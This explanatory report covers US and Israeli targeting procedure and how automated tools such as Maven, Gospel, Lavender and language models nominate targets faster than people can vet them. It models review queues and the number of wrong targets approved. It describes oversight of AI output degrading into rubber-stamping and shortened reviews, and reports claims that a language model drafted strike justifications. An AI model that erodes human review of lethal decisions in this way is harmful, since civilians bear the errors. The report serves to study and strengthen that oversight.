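# Target vetting capacity when automated tools nominate targets at scale

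## How a proposed target is checked before it is approved

Targeting is the process by which armed forces choose what to attack and the means of attacking it. Analysts collect reports on a person, an object or a place, and someone proposes it as a target. Other people then check whether the intelligence is sound and whether a strike would be lawful, and a commander decides. Their review capacity is the number of targets they can check to a stated standard in a given time. It depends on how many trained analysts, lawyers and planners a headquarters has and on how long each case takes. Software can now propose targets far faster than people can check them.

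Much of the United States' procedure is public. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) sets out how forces from several services select and approve targets, and commanders follow it unless they judge that exceptional circumstances require otherwise. The Joint Chiefs' *Target Development Standards* (2016), an instruction with many pages marked for official use only, covers what staffs must record about each target and who does the work. Both texts are some years old, and web access to current joint publications requires a military identity card, according to the legend of *Joint Doctrine Pubs* (2025), the Joint Chiefs' chart of the series. The wording now in force may therefore differ from what outsiders can read.

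### From first report to target record

Suppose a drone films men carrying long crates from a truck into a warehouse on the edge of a town at night. A week earlier, an informant said that an armed group keeps rockets on the same street. These two reports do not yet make the warehouse a target. The Joint Chiefs of Staff define a target as an entity or object that performs a function for the adversary and that a force considers for possible action. An analyst therefore first has to state the warehouse's function, which is to store rockets for the group's units in this district. She can then nominate the warehouse, which means proposing it as a target that still needs approval.

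A proposed target has to meet only basic criteria to be nominated. It should fail if the analyst cannot explain what it does for the enemy or how acting against it would serve one of the commander's objectives. The Joint Chiefs of Staff want a causal chain linking every target to an objective, and they caution staffs against "simply servicing a list of targets".

The analyst next opens an electronic target folder, a set of linked web pages filed under an identification code, and enters the building's coordinates, construction, normal activity, neighbours and any legal notes. She must also judge what the store is worth to the group. If the group could move its rockets to another building overnight, a strike would achieve little, however accurate the intelligence. Popular Science's *The Pentagon won’t say why its targeting manual was released online* quotes some of the questions that staffs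 must answer under the 2016 instruction, including how the enemy would react to losing the target. It also quotes a rule on folders that reach vetting without even minimal entries on two subjects, collateral damage and intelligence gain and loss. Collateral damage is incidental harm to people or property that are not lawful targets. Intelligence gain and loss matters here because bombing the warehouse would end whatever analysts were learning by watching it.

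When the folder meets the command's quality standards, the warehouse goes on a list of candidate targets. The shared US intelligence database has separate rules for adding and changing records. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, only accounts with the right authority can create, change or delete records in its controlled part; other contributors submit proposed records and corrections for the responsible organization to review. But any account with producer permissions can create records in the "you-build-it-you-own-it" parts of the database. A tool that drafted a thousand records in a day could therefore overwhelm the reviewers of the controlled part or fill the other parts with records that no outside specialist had read.

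### Vetting: is the intelligence right?

Vetting checks whether the intelligence supporting a nominated target is accurate and current. For the warehouse, a reviewer would go back to the film and the informant's report to check whether they refer to the same building or only the same street, whether the crates could hold irrigation pipe, and whether anyone has seen activity there since. The reviewer would also check whether a shop trades from the front half, which would make the building dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilians and fighters. The reviewer should reject the target or return it for more work if the evidence does not support the stated function, if it is out of date, or if the coordinates point to the wrong building.

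The Joint Chiefs of Staff use "vetting" more narrowly, to mean a review that the commander of a joint force may request and that the national intelligence agencies support. Its purpose is to get the target's function right and to raise anything the commander should weigh. The review is optional and suits targets that the commander thinks could easily be mischaracterized, or that may be dual-use. The Joint Chiefs say it "should not be a universal requirement for all targets" because sending every target to the agencies would strain them and take analysts away from high-risk cases. The agencies advise the commander on how risky and uncertain the target is, but he may strike regardless.

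By 2018, then, the United States had put in writing that not every target needed this check. The wording is not entirely consistent, since the same publication elsewhere describes planned targets as "properly vetted and validated", as if all of them went through both stages. If vetting is optional, no outside agency has to look at the warehouse, and the soundness of the intelligence depends on the command's own analysts and their quality control. Someone also has to decide in advance which targets carry a high risk of error, and that person works largely from the folder, so a mistaken folder will probably go for vetting if the analysts recorded many doubts but may not if they were confident.

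Speed was already a concern in 2016. The Joint Chiefs of Staff list a defined timeframe for "expedited" vetting among the changes in that year's instruction, which suggests that the ordinary pace had not suited every commander. They also warn in bold type that failures of diligence in developing targets can, in extreme cases, have "negative strategic repercussions" for the United States and its allies, as Aftergood (2016) notes in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*.

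### Validation: may the force strike it, and should it?

Validation checks whether striking a vetted target is lawful, permitted by the rules of engagement (the orders that govern when a force may use its weapons) and useful to the commander's aims. The Joint Chiefs of Staff assign it to a target validation board or a similar body. Military lawyers advise on the rules of engagement and the law of war, which requires attackers to verify targets. Civil affairs officers advise on protected sites. If the board accepts the target, it goes on the joint target list, or on a restricted list if the force may strike it only under certain conditions, such as a ban on cluster munitions.

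A target can pass vetting and still fail validation. A warehouse may really hold rockets, but the rules of engagement may forbid strikes in that town, or destroying the warehouse may not serve any of the commander's objectives. Validation is much less effective at catching errors made in vetting. A lawyer on the board applies the law to the facts in the folder, so if the folder wrongly describes a grain store as a rocket store, the strike can be a mistake even if the legal reasoning is faultless.

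### The no-strike list and the estimate of civilian harm

Staffs also compare the warehouse with the no-strike list, a register of places that forces may not attack, such as hospitals, schools, religious sites and the embassies of countries outside the conflict. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also have planners consult the list when they choose weapons and when they decide on targets at short notice. A match should stop the strike, but the absence of a match is less conclusive because the list includes only places that someone has entered. If a clinic moved into the building next door last month, the check will miss it unless someone has heard about the move and updated the list.

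Then trained and certified staff estimate the collateral damage. They make a separate estimate for each weapon, so the expected damage from striking a warehouse may be unacceptable with a large bomb but acceptable with a smaller one that has a different fuse. The commander uses the estimate to judge proportionality, the rule that expected civilian harm must not be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Under Joint Chiefs of Staff doctrine, the commander cannot judge this by a number alone. If the expected harm exceeds the limits set for the theatre, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President. Otherwise, staff can change the weapon, add a restriction or drop the target.

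The estimate of civilians at risk, like validation, relies on the identification. If the men with the crates are actually a merchant's porters, the staff will have counted them as fighters instead of civilians.

### What the commander approves

A validated target must still be added to a plan. The air, land, maritime and other components put forward the targets they want engaged in a given period, and staffs merge these requests into a draft list in order of priority. (US doctrine uses "nomination" for this request too, though it comes long after the first proposal.) If the draft has more targets than the force can engage, planners draw a cut line where they expect aircraft and weapons to run out. The commander approves the list, with or without changes, or rejects it.

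According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, target development produces "extensive, detailed target folders", which staff condense into short target briefs and worksheets for the planners. The planners then brief the commander on the recommended plan and the reasons for it. The commander therefore approves the warehouse as a target based on a summary of its folder, which is a sensible division of labour as long as other people have checked the folder itself.

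Intelligence on a target also becomes outdated over time. If considerable time has passed since validation, the Joint Chiefs of Staff want the intelligence agencies to have another chance to raise concerns before the commander decides. Repeating the intelligence check on a target already listed is called re-vetting. It matters a good deal for a site like this one, because a family could move in a week after the rockets are gone. During execution, staffs are supposed to check again that a planned target still serves an objective and that they have located it accurately.

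### Planned and short-notice targets

Everything so far describes deliberate targeting, in which a force plans its action against a target it already knows about. The force attacks some of these targets at a set time and keeps others "on call", with a plan ready for the right moment. Dynamic targeting deals with targets of opportunity, usually within the current 24 hours. These targets may be previously unknown, or already on a list but not in the day's plan.

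The warehouse would normally be a deliberate target. But suppose the drone now shows men loading rockets onto a launcher in the yard. The launcher may leave in ten minutes, so the time available for review depends on the enemy's movements. The Joint Chiefs of Staff divide the work into six steps: find the target, fix its position, track it, decide whether and how to act (the "target" step), engage it and assess the result. The fourth step begins with validation and also includes estimating collateral damage, choosing a weapon and clearing friendly forces from the area. Staff may do several of these tasks at once. A single aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can find and identify a target, then attack it after a "much abbreviated coordination and approval process".

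The same general standard of diligence applies to deliberate and dynamic targeting, but the Joint Chiefs of Staff accept that a dynamic target may be described in less detail before the attack. They require enough intelligence to meet the operational and legal requirements, which leaves the reviewer to decide, under time pressure, how much is enough. Their main remedy is to do as much of the coordination and decision-making as possible in advance.

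Reviewers have little choice but to hurry when the target is a moving launcher, but they usually have hours or days to review a building. If they rush that review, the pressure likely comes from something other than the target, such as the length of the queue or the number of strikes a commander wants by morning.

### Where the software enters

A decision-support system is software that analyses data and recommends targets or actions to the people who formally decide. Weapons planners have long used computer models to predict what a munition will do to a structure and how much harm it might cause nearby, but only for targets that people have already chosen. A decision-support system can help identify the target in the first place. It might compare the drone film with intercepted calls and past strikes, flag the warehouse as a probable weapons store, and draft part of the folder. Later, it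 can also rank the candidates or suggest a weapon.

Armed forces that use automated tools to nominate targets often say that a human approves every strike, but the amount of checking behind an approval can vary widely. The approver might watch the footage, read the informant's report and ask for another drone flight. They might instead read only a summary, or approve the target as one line in a list of eighty, without examining any of the evidence. The difference is greater when the same software nominated the target and wrote the summary, because the approver may then see nothing that could show the software was wrong.

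US doctrine provides for headquarters that have more targeting work than their analysts can handle. A higher command can keep the job of building target folders when a subordinate force lacks the capacity. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also allow a force to pass production tasks to supporting organizations and, when those are full, allow its command to ask the Joint Staff to spread the work among others. All of these arrangements rely on trained people from another office. They suit a surge in one theatre, but would help much less if every command adopted tools that multiplied its nominations in the same year.

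## How automated tools raise the number of proposed targets

To build a target by hand, an analyst has to find an object, identify it, gather the reports that mention it and write the target folder. Software can now do part of each step. Object-detection programs search imagery, scoring programs rate people by their resemblance to known fighters, fusion platforms put separate intelligence feeds on one map, and language models search and summarise records. Most of the public evidence concerns Gospel and Lavender, which the Israeli military has used in Gaza, and the Maven Smart System, which US forces used in the war with Iran that began in February 2026.

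Much of what outsiders know about Maven comes from one reporter, Bloomberg's Katrina Manson, who published a book about it in 2026. Think tanks and magazines repeat figures from her interviews, so their agreement confirms those figures less strongly than independent reporting would.

### Finding objects in images

Armed forces collect far more imagery than their analysts can examine. In 2022 an executive at the satellite company Maxar said one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its satellite images, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. The Pentagon launched Project Maven in 2017 to have software do the first search of drone video. Google worked on it until its employees protested in 2018. Palantir, a data-analysis company, then built the Maven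 Smart System, the platform where staff see and use the results.

A detection model learns from images in which people have outlined and named objects. In a new image, it outlines each area that resembles one of those objects and attaches a label and a confidence score. Maven shows these outlines as yellow boxes on drone or satellite footage. Lowering the minimum confidence score adds boxes, both for objects that a stricter setting would miss and for false alarms.

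A model may examine each frame of a video separately. At 30 frames a second, a lorry in view for ten seconds can then produce 300 detections unless other software links them into a single track. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson told Hendrix (2026) that during the first trials, in Somalia, the software's boxes around objects flickered on and off as it recognised them in one frame and lost them in the next. The software also marked so many things that the analysts soon stopped using it.

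The labels may also be too coarse to determine whether a target is valid. Microsoft, one of the early suppliers, cut its categories to "people" and "vehicles" because finer distinctions were too hard, Manson said in Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran*. Experienced analysts could tell a weapon on someone's shoulder from a basket of groceries, though the difference might be only three pixels. When a box is labelled "person", the analyst must still establish whether that person is a civilian.

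Maven's early detections were wrong more than half the time, according to *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (Kraus, 2026), a review of Manson's book. During the Iran war, Air Force Times cited Pentagon data, published by Bloomberg in 2024, showing that Maven's identifications were correct about 60% of the time, and less than 30% of the time in bad weather or poor visibility, while human analysts were correct 84% of the time. Those figures are out of date because developers have kept retraining the models. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, for example, US staff had companies retrain them overnight to cope with snow and tanks, Manson says in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026). CSIS reports that the platform as a whole has improved dramatically since 2024 but gives no newer detection rate, and the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment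 on how Maven performed against Iran, according to Newsmax.

A single accuracy rate, even a newer one, would not show how much work false detections create for reviewers, because it combines them with missed targets. A missed tank creates no work for reviewers, but a tractor labelled as a tank gives them another case. Confidence scores may not help to sort the cases either. According to Air Force Times, an Air Force general said in 2021 that an experimental targeting program had been right about 25% of the time in real conditions, while its confidence score was 90%.

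### Scoring people and listing buildings

Gospel lists buildings and other structures to attack, while Lavender rates people in Gaza by their suspected links to armed groups, according to Human Rights Watch's *Questions and Answers* (2024). Published accounts describe what Gospel produces better than how it works. Longreads' *A Mass Assassination Factory* (2023), an extract from an investigation by the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, describes Gospel as generating targets almost automatically.

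Staff supplied Lavender with data on people they already believed to be fighters. The program learned which characteristics those people shared, looked for those characteristics in the wider population, and gave each person a score from 1 to 100 (Fortune, 2024). Someone must choose a cut-off score before the results can be used as a list of suspects.

Even a good scoring program can put many people who are not fighters on such a list, because it scores so many of them. In an invented example, a program scores a million adults, of whom 20,000 are fighters. If it flags 90% of the fighters and only 1% of everyone else, the list will hold 18,000 fighters and 9,800 other people, so more than a third of the names will be wrong. Lowering the cut-off lengthens the list mainly by adding people who are not fighters, since most of the fighters are already on it.

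A high score also gives a reviewer less information than an analyst's statement of what a target does for the enemy. It shows that someone's recorded behaviour resembles that of known fighters, which might be true of a fighter's brother or a police officer. The reviewer still needs evidence of what the person does.

A 2021 book by an author calling himself Brigadier General Y.S. made the case for building such a machine. *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), the +972 investigation that brought the system to public notice, reports that he was the commander of Unit 8200, Israel's signals intelligence unit. The book described people as a bottleneck both in finding targets and in approving them. A program that generates names eases the shortage of people to find targets, but it gives the people who approve targets more work.

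### Joining the feeds

An object marked on a screen is rarely enough to justify a nomination. Someone has to connect it with intercepted calls, radar tracks, older reports and the position of friendly forces, which used to take up most of an analyst's day. According to CSIS, Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who ran Project Maven in its first years, said in March 2026 that staff had once spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. The percentages sound like a rough impression, but they show that he expected software to save time on assembling data.

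Maven puts these sources on one map. US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, was using 179 of them in 2024. Without leaving the platform, a user can select a detection, check what other sources show at the same location, compare the aircraft and weapons within reach by distance, fuel and time to strike, and order the attack. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer said in 2026 that this work had previously involved eight or nine separate systems, and that people moved detections between them by hand. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, a paper from the British defence institute RUSI, includes estimating collateral damage among the tasks that AI tools may perform inside Maven, and notes that the degree of automation varies by task.

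Moving a detection by hand was slow, but someone had to look at it at each step. On a single platform, one click can move a detection forward. According to Kraus, an officer who was sceptical at first told Manson that he ended up agreeing with the algorithm in a rapid "Accept. Accept. Accept."

More staff also have access to these functions now. Maven reportedly had over 20,000 users in May 2025, and Manson told Democracy Now! in March 2026 that it had more than 25,000 accounts. CSIS estimates the current number at roughly 80,000, but it extrapolates from Palantir's claim that the user base doubles every six months.

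### Searching and summarising records

Language models are programs that learn from large amounts of text and can answer questions and write prose. Maven used one of them, Anthropic's Claude, during the Iran war. CSIS reports that Sean Batir, a former chief technology officer for Maven, told Manson that such models can take in thousands of detections from computer vision and look for patterns over time. Palantir's documents also describe a tool for analysing files that users upload.

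An officer could ask for every building in a district where lorries had arrived at night in the past month and get a list with the relevant reports attached. Each query might produce dozens of candidates that no analyst had been looking for. The model can also reduce the writing needed for a target folder, so a force with more detections than people to write them up could nominate more targets without detecting anything new.

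Sources disagree about Claude's role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps other models work together and does not directly recommend targets. According to Air Force Times, Claude ranked targets by strategic importance and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Manson's account falls between these two. She told Fresh Air, a US radio programme, that language models help with everything short of signing off a target, and in Bateman and Manson she says that they speed up the steps before a decision but do not find targets in imagery. If Claude did draft legal justifications, reviewers may have been assessing strikes using arguments that software had written in favour of them.

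### What the published figures count

Some published figures count detections, while others count nominations, targets "processed" or targets struck. A "processed" target has gone through some step on a platform, but the source may not specify which step. One lorry can account for 300 detections, one nomination and no strike, so a ratio between different kinds of figures means very little.

Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, made the best-known claim about Gospel. He said in 2023 that it had generated 100 new targets a day in Gaza during the fighting of May 2021, whereas staff had at times created 50 in a year. Both numbers count nominations, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from the software, because it sets a rate from an 11-day war, when a lot of intelligence was coming in and commanders wanted targets at once, against a year of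 routine work. The military had also created a new targets division, and one person who worked there said staff felt that their superiors judged them by how many targets they produced.

The published figure for Lavender is a total rather than a daily rate. Abraham, who interviewed six Israeli intelligence officers, reports that the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants. In a statement quoted in Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024), the Israeli military called Lavender "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence on members of armed groups. By that account, the 37,000 would be records for analysts to consult, while the officers describe them as nominations. The same list could serve either purpose, so the difference lies in how staff used it.

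The most quoted American figure comes from *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco 2024), which reports that roughly 20 people from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven in exercises, matched the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 people in the Iraq war. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco 2026) dates the result to 2022, whereas CSIS attributes it to exercises in 2023 and 2024. Probasco does not give the number of targets or the share that either group got wrong. Units in the exercises fired at practice targets, so nobody could hit a family home by mistake. The result is reasonable evidence that software reduces the labour needed to process a target, but it is little evidence of how well 20 people would check real targets. Army leaders nevertheless hoped to reach a thousand decisions an hour, counting targets dismissed as well as chosen.

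The same corps also used Maven during the war in Ukraine. Kraus reports that in 2022 the corps passed locations to the Ukrainians as "points of interest", 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest. These were effectively target nominations, and the Ukrainians decided what to strike.

GZERO Media (2026) gives far larger figures, citing Manson as saying that Maven could process around 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 afterwards. The claim seems to come from an unnamed official at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which handled Maven's computer vision. CSIS quotes such an official from Manson's book as saying that language models made targeting five times faster, on top of a tenfold gain from computer vision. The figures come without a definition of "process", and some retellings have changed the word to "hit".

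The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* reports that US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war and, citing a Central Command fact sheet, more than 13,000 in 38 days. That is an average of about 340 a day. After three weeks, CSIS analysts estimated 300 to 500 a day, Newsmax reports. The 5,000 figure is therefore a claim about how many targets the platform could handle in a day, which is far more than US forces struck.

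Comparisons with earlier wars are no more reliable. CSIS calls the first day's total a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven, while the host of Fresh Air put it at nearly double the scale of the opening of the 2003 Iraq campaign. In remarks broadcast by Democracy Now!, Shyam Sankar, Palantir's chief technology officer, said that 50 to 100 people had needed six months to plan about 1,000 targets in 2003, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. That would make each planner more than a thousand times as productive, and Sankar's company sells the system. His figure of 50 to 100 people is also hard to reconcile with the 2,000 in the army comparison, unless the two figures describe different jobs. The number of strikes also depends on aircraft, missiles and nearby bases, and Manson told Hendrix that the first day's total was not necessarily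 the result of AI.

Many of the Iranian targets came from lists that intelligence staffs had built up over years. According to Defense One, an intelligence directorate assembles a database of thousands of possible targets, which planners later turn into a war plan, and Maven cross-references such databases with newer information. Strikes fell from 1,000 on the first day to a few hundred a day afterwards, which would fit a force that began with a prepared list, although a shortage of aircraft or munitions could also explain this. For a known base or factory, Maven probably did more to shorten the time between an old record and an attack than to find the target. Such places mainly needed re-vetting, while mobile launchers and other new finds needed the full review. Staff had reportedly relied on an outdated record for a school that a US missile struck in Minab.

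## The arithmetic of reviewing more targets than there are reviewers for

Whether a headquarters can keep up with its nominations depends on how many arrive, how long each review takes and how many reviewers it has. Outsiders rarely know all three figures for a real headquarters, so the example below uses invented numbers.

Suppose 50 reviewers each work ten hours a day and spend 30 minutes on each target. Together they have 500 hours, enough for 1,000 reviews a day. If automated tools nominate 1,200 targets a day, the backlog grows by 200 a day. If the tools nominate 5,000 and the commander wants them all reviewed that day, the reviewers can spend only six minutes on each target.

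### Why queues form before reviewers run out of time

Let λ be the number of nominations per working hour, s the hours that each review takes and c the number of reviewers. Utilisation, written ρ, is the share of the reviewers' time that incoming work takes up:

ρ = λs/c

With 800 nominations a day, 80 arrive per working hour, so ρ = 80 × 0.5 / 50 = 0.8. At 1,000 a day ρ reaches 1, and at 1,200 it is 1.2.

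Queues form even when ρ is below 1, because nominations arrive in bunches and some cases take much longer to review than others. If nominations arrived at regular intervals and every review took exactly half an hour, no queue would form until ρ passed 1. A reviewer who has nothing to do at ten o'clock cannot save that time for the rush at noon. The noon queue shrinks only when reviewers have spare time later, and near full utilisation they have hardly any.

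Queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, has a simple formula for a single reviewer when both arrivals and review times are random (with many short reviews and a few very long ones). The mean wait before a review begins is:

sρ/(1 − ρ)

With 30-minute reviews, the mean wait is 2 hours at 80% utilisation and 9.5 hours at 95%. The reviewer's load rises by less than a fifth, but the share of time left for clearing a queue falls from 20% to 5%.

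A few long cases can add a lot to the wait. *Queue & AI* (Bartolucci and Vivo, 2026), which models offices where people check AI output, uses a more general formula that multiplies this wait by a factor for how much review times vary. If every review took exactly 30 minutes, the wait at 0.8 would be 1 hour instead of 2. If most reviews took ten minutes but a few took half a day, the wait could be well over 2 hours, even with the same average review time.

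Cases wait much less time when fifty reviewers share one queue than when one reviewer works alone, because one of the fifty will soon be free. Under the same random assumptions, the mean wait is less than a minute at 0.8 utilization and under eight minutes at 0.95. This works only if any reviewer can take any case. Bartolucci and Vivo point out that the real limit is often a small group of senior people or specialists. If only one analyst understands the dialect in a set of intercepted calls, her cases will queue as they would for a single reviewer, even if her colleagues are idle.

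Software can also make nominations arrive less evenly. A program that searches a night's drone footage might deliver 600 nominations at eight in the morning, and 50 reviewers would need six hours to work through them, even if the day's total were well within their capacity.

Returned cases also add to the load. If the tools nominate 900 targets a day and reviewers send back 15% of the cases they review, these cases later need another review, and some are sent back again. Reviewers then face about 1,060 reviews a day, which exceeds their capacity even though the 900 nominations alone would not.

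The backlog grows for as long as utilisation stays above 1. At 1,200 nominations a day, it reaches 6,000 after 30 days. If reviewers take the oldest cases first, a target nominated on the thirtieth day waits six days, by which time a mobile launcher will have moved and a building may have new occupants. Some of those targets will then need re-vetting, which takes up more of the same reviewers' time.

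### Little's law

Little's law connects the size of a queue to the time that cases spend in it. If L is the average number of cases in a system, λ the rate at which they arrive and W the average time each one spends there, then:

L = λW

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 e-mails a day that need an answer and has 150 waiting on average. Dividing 150 by 50 gives her average reply time, three days, without timing any individual message. By the same calculation, if a headquarters steadily receives 800 nominations a day and has 1,600 under review or waiting, each takes an average of two days to get through review.

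*Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) explains that the law holds because every case in a queue is also waiting. The total hours that cases spend in the queue during a week, divided by the number of hours in the week, give the average queue length. The same total divided by the number of cases gives the average wait. The law therefore holds over a finite period, even when cases arrive unevenly, and regardless of the order in which reviewers work.

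When the backlog is growing, however, the law gives an average that counts only the waiting done so far. In the first 30 days at 1,200 nominations a day, the queue averages 3,000 targets, so that average is 2.5 days. The targets still in the queue on the last day have up to six more days to wait.

The law also applies to cases under review, so outsiders can use it to calculate the longest the average review could last. If 50 reviewers handle one case at a time and 500 cases an hour pass through, the average review cannot last more than 50/500 of an hour, or six minutes, whatever the written procedure requires. The same calculation works for the well-known figures from the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps. If a cell of about 20 people made the thousand decisions an hour that army leaders hoped for, each decision would get at most 72 seconds of one person's time on average. Some of those decisions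 could be quick dismissals, which would leave longer for the rest.

### How many wrong targets pass

Suppose that tools nominate N targets, that a share e of them are wrong, and that reviewers have a catch rate of d, meaning that they reject that share of the wrong ones. The number of wrong targets that pass is:

N × e × (1 − d)

In *Flow-by-Flow*, Naito (2026) applies the same formula to patent offices, courts and scientific journals that receive more AI-assisted submissions than their staff can read. He argues that when reviewers have more work than time, they either leave some items unread or read all of them less carefully, and d falls in both cases. He cites evidence that patent examiners, who get fewer hours per application after a promotion, then search less and grant more patents, and that those patents are less likely to be valid.

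Estimating the number of targets requires an assumption about how d depends on review time. Bartolucci and Vivo assume diminishing returns, with each extra minute catching the same fraction of the remaining errors, except perhaps for some that no amount of reading will reveal. If we ignore those undetectable errors and suppose that a 30-minute review catches 80% of wrong targets, a six-minute review catches about 28%.

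Suppose a tool nominates 1,000 targets a day and 10% are wrong. Reviewers spend 30 minutes on each target, catch 80 of the 100 wrong ones and approve the other 20. A newer tool nominates 5,000 a day and only 2% are wrong. That is also 100 wrong targets, but the same reviewers now have six minutes per target, so they catch 28 and approve 72. The error rate has fallen to a fifth of what it was, but more than three times as many wrong targets get through. To bring that number back to 20 with six-minute reviews, the newer tool would have to be wrong only about once in 180 nominations.

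The new tool still looks better when measured by the percentage of approved targets that are wrong. If reviewers never reject a correct target, they approve 920 targets a day with the old tool, of which 2.2% are wrong, and 4,972 with the new one, of which 1.4% are wrong. A commander can use this percentage to judge how far to trust the next target on the list, but estimating how many people will die by mistake requires the total number of wrong targets approved.

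Naito considers the objection that weak oversight is acceptable when AI makes fewer mistakes than people do, and answers that the absolute number of failures is what counts in fields with severe harms. His answer is sound if the force strikes the extra targets. But if it has aircraft for only 400 strikes a day and picks targets at random from the approved list, it would hit about nine wrong targets a day with the old tool and six with the new one. The new tool causes more mistaken strikes only when strikes increase along with approvals. Even then, a commander might argue that a faster campaign would end sooner and cause fewer mistakes overall, but that depends on how the enemy will react, which no targeting tool can establish.

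A headquarters may also fail to notice that its reviews have got worse. Naito observes that most of the errors it can count are ones that reviewers catch, while the ones they miss go unrecorded. In the example, rejections fall from 8% of nominations to less than 1%. The tool's greater accuracy explains most of the drop, but shorter reviews explain the rest. If the reviewers had still had half an hour for each case, they would have rejected 1.6% of nominations, nearly three times the share they reject in six minutes. A commander could misread the whole drop as proof of a better tool.

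### Ways to absorb a shortfall

A headquarters with 5,000 nominations a day and time for 1,000 full reviews has seven basic options. The figures below assume the better tool, with 100 wrong targets among the 5,000.

| Response | What happens each day | Wrong targets approved each day |
|---|---|---|
| Let targets wait | 1,000 get a full review and 4,000 join the backlog | 4 |
| Add reviewers | 250 people give every target a full review | 20 |
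| Shorten reviews | Every target gets six minutes | 72 |
| Lower the approval standard | Reviewers require less evidence, so each case takes less time | Depends on which requirement goes |
| Skip checks | 1,000 get a full review and 4,000 pass without one | 84 |
| Sample | Reviewers check a random 1,000 and use the results to decide about the rest | 4 if the force holds back the rest, 84 if it approves them |
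| Nominate less | The tools put forward only 1,000 targets | 4, or fewer if the tools drop their weakest candidates first |

Letting targets wait for review is less safe than nominating fewer, although the two look equally safe in the table because it covers only one day. The backlog grows by 4,000 every day, and commanders who want targets will press the reviewers to clear it.

Adding reviewers keeps the standard intact, but the headquarters would need five times as many trained people. Naito shows why it is hard to keep up with steady growth by hiring. If the workload grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones the overload by only 2.6 years, while halving a moderate growth rate roughly doubles the time left. His analysis covers institutions that must accept work from anyone who submits it and excludes those that control their own caseload. Armed forces mostly fall into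 the excluded group because they can set their tools to nominate fewer targets, so they have less need than a patent office to keep hiring.

Shortening reviews and lowering the standard can look alike from outside. A commander who lowers the standard, for example by accepting one intelligence source where the rules used to require two, makes a decision that others can examine. When reviews get shorter under pressure, reviewers stop meeting a written standard that hasn't changed, often without anyone deciding that they should.

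Reviewers may also start skipping cases for reasons that seem sensible to them. In the model by Bartolucci and Vivo, a reviewer glances at each item, judges how risky it looks and checks it only if the risk exceeds a threshold. The threshold rises as the queue gets longer, because every minute spent on one item delays all the others. In one of their calculations, a larger share of risky items raised the threshold from about 11% to 33%, so reviewers left more doubtful items unchecked when there were more of them. The threshold is lower when missed errors do more harm. In targeting, civilians suffer much of that harm, while reviewers feel the pressure of the queue directly, so they could easily set the threshold too high.

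Software companies already face this choice. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) follows a company that set a goal of doubling its developers' output with AI. Human reviewers took about 20% longer over AI-written changes, and the company kept up by sending work through automated review and approval instead. The number of changes that developers later had to undo rose more slowly than the total number of changes, but that count misses defects that nobody has found. A force also cannot undo a strike the way a company can undo a bad change to its software.

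Whether reviewers should look at every case briefly or drop some and spend longer on the rest depends on how accuracy improves with time. *Task Release Control for Decision Making Queues* (Srivastava, Carli and colleagues, 2010) considers a person who watches camera feeds and makes yes-or-no decisions. It assumes that accuracy stays low until a critical moment and then jumps, as when an analyst needs several minutes to understand a scene. In its example, the operator has ten tasks and 30 seconds. Spending three seconds on each would produce about 1.2 correct decisions, while dropping six and spending 7.5 seconds on each of the other four would produce about 3.7. If accuracy instead rises quickly at first and then levels off, it is best to give every task equal time.

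How that result applies to targets depends on what happens to the ones reviewers drop. If the force holds them back, it loses some opportunities but approves no unreviewed targets. If it approves them, as in the "skip checks" row, it approves 84 wrong targets a day, more than with six-minute reviews for every target. But if accuracy follows a curve like the one Srivastava and colleagues assume, six-minute reviews might catch almost no wrong targets, and they would then be the worse choice.

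*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that use AI agents, recommends that managers set a maximum workload per reviewer in advance. When the load exceeds it, the system must slow down, pause low-priority work or get more reviewers, but it may not shorten reviews. For a force with aircraft for 400 strikes a day, the easiest way to follow this rule would be to choose the 400 most valuable nominations before review instead of after it. The 50 reviewers could then spend 75 minutes on each. They would also need to review some replacements for rejected targets, but far fewer than 4,600.

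### What the example leaves out

Real workloads vary far more from day to day than in the example. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day of the war with Iran but averaged about 340 a day. At the invented rate of 30 minutes per target, reviewing the first day's targets would take more than 500 hours, while an average day's would take about 170. A force with enough reviewers for an average day would be badly short on the first day unless they had started reviewing well before it.

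Reviewers also have to take urgent targets first. A launcher that may leave in ten minutes goes ahead of a warehouse, but if both take equally long to review, this adds as much waiting for the warehouse as it saves for the launcher, and the average wait stays the same. Under constant overload, the least urgent targets might never be reviewed.

Cases also differ in difficulty. Reviewers who want to show progress may clear the easy ones first, so the backlog fills up with dual-use buildings and people whose identity is uncertain. Six thousand such cases would take 50 reviewers much longer than six days.

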